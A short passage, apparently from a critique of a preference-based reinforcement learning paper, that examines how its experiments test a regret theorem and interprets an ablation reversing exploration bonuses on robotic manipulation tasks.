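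These experiments do not test most of the theorem's assumptions. The labels were simulated, so they had no human bias and a reward function was certain to exist. The evaluation used the learned policy without exploration bonuses, whereas regret also counts the episodes in which the agent explores. Once the labels run out, UBP2 stops planning and follows its learned policy. The theorem does not cover this phase, which makes up most of training. At the listed rate of 12 labels per 2,500 steps, a budget of 500 lasts for about 105,000 of the million steps. An average over training also can't show whether regret is sublinear. Checking this would require a plot of cumulative regret against the number of episodes, like the one for PROSTO.

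In a further experiment, Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of the bonuses at test time, so the planner avoided uncertain plans. Success fell from 77.7% to 30.8% on Drawer Open and from 86.2% to 51.0% on Coffee Button, but only from 89.5% to 85.9% on Faucet Open. They suspect the ensemble's uncertainty is a useful guide for exploration but a poor measure of risk. The drop could mean that the widths are invalid, but a planner with valid, very large widths would also avoid good plans. Checking the widths against the simulator's true reward would distinguish these two explanations.
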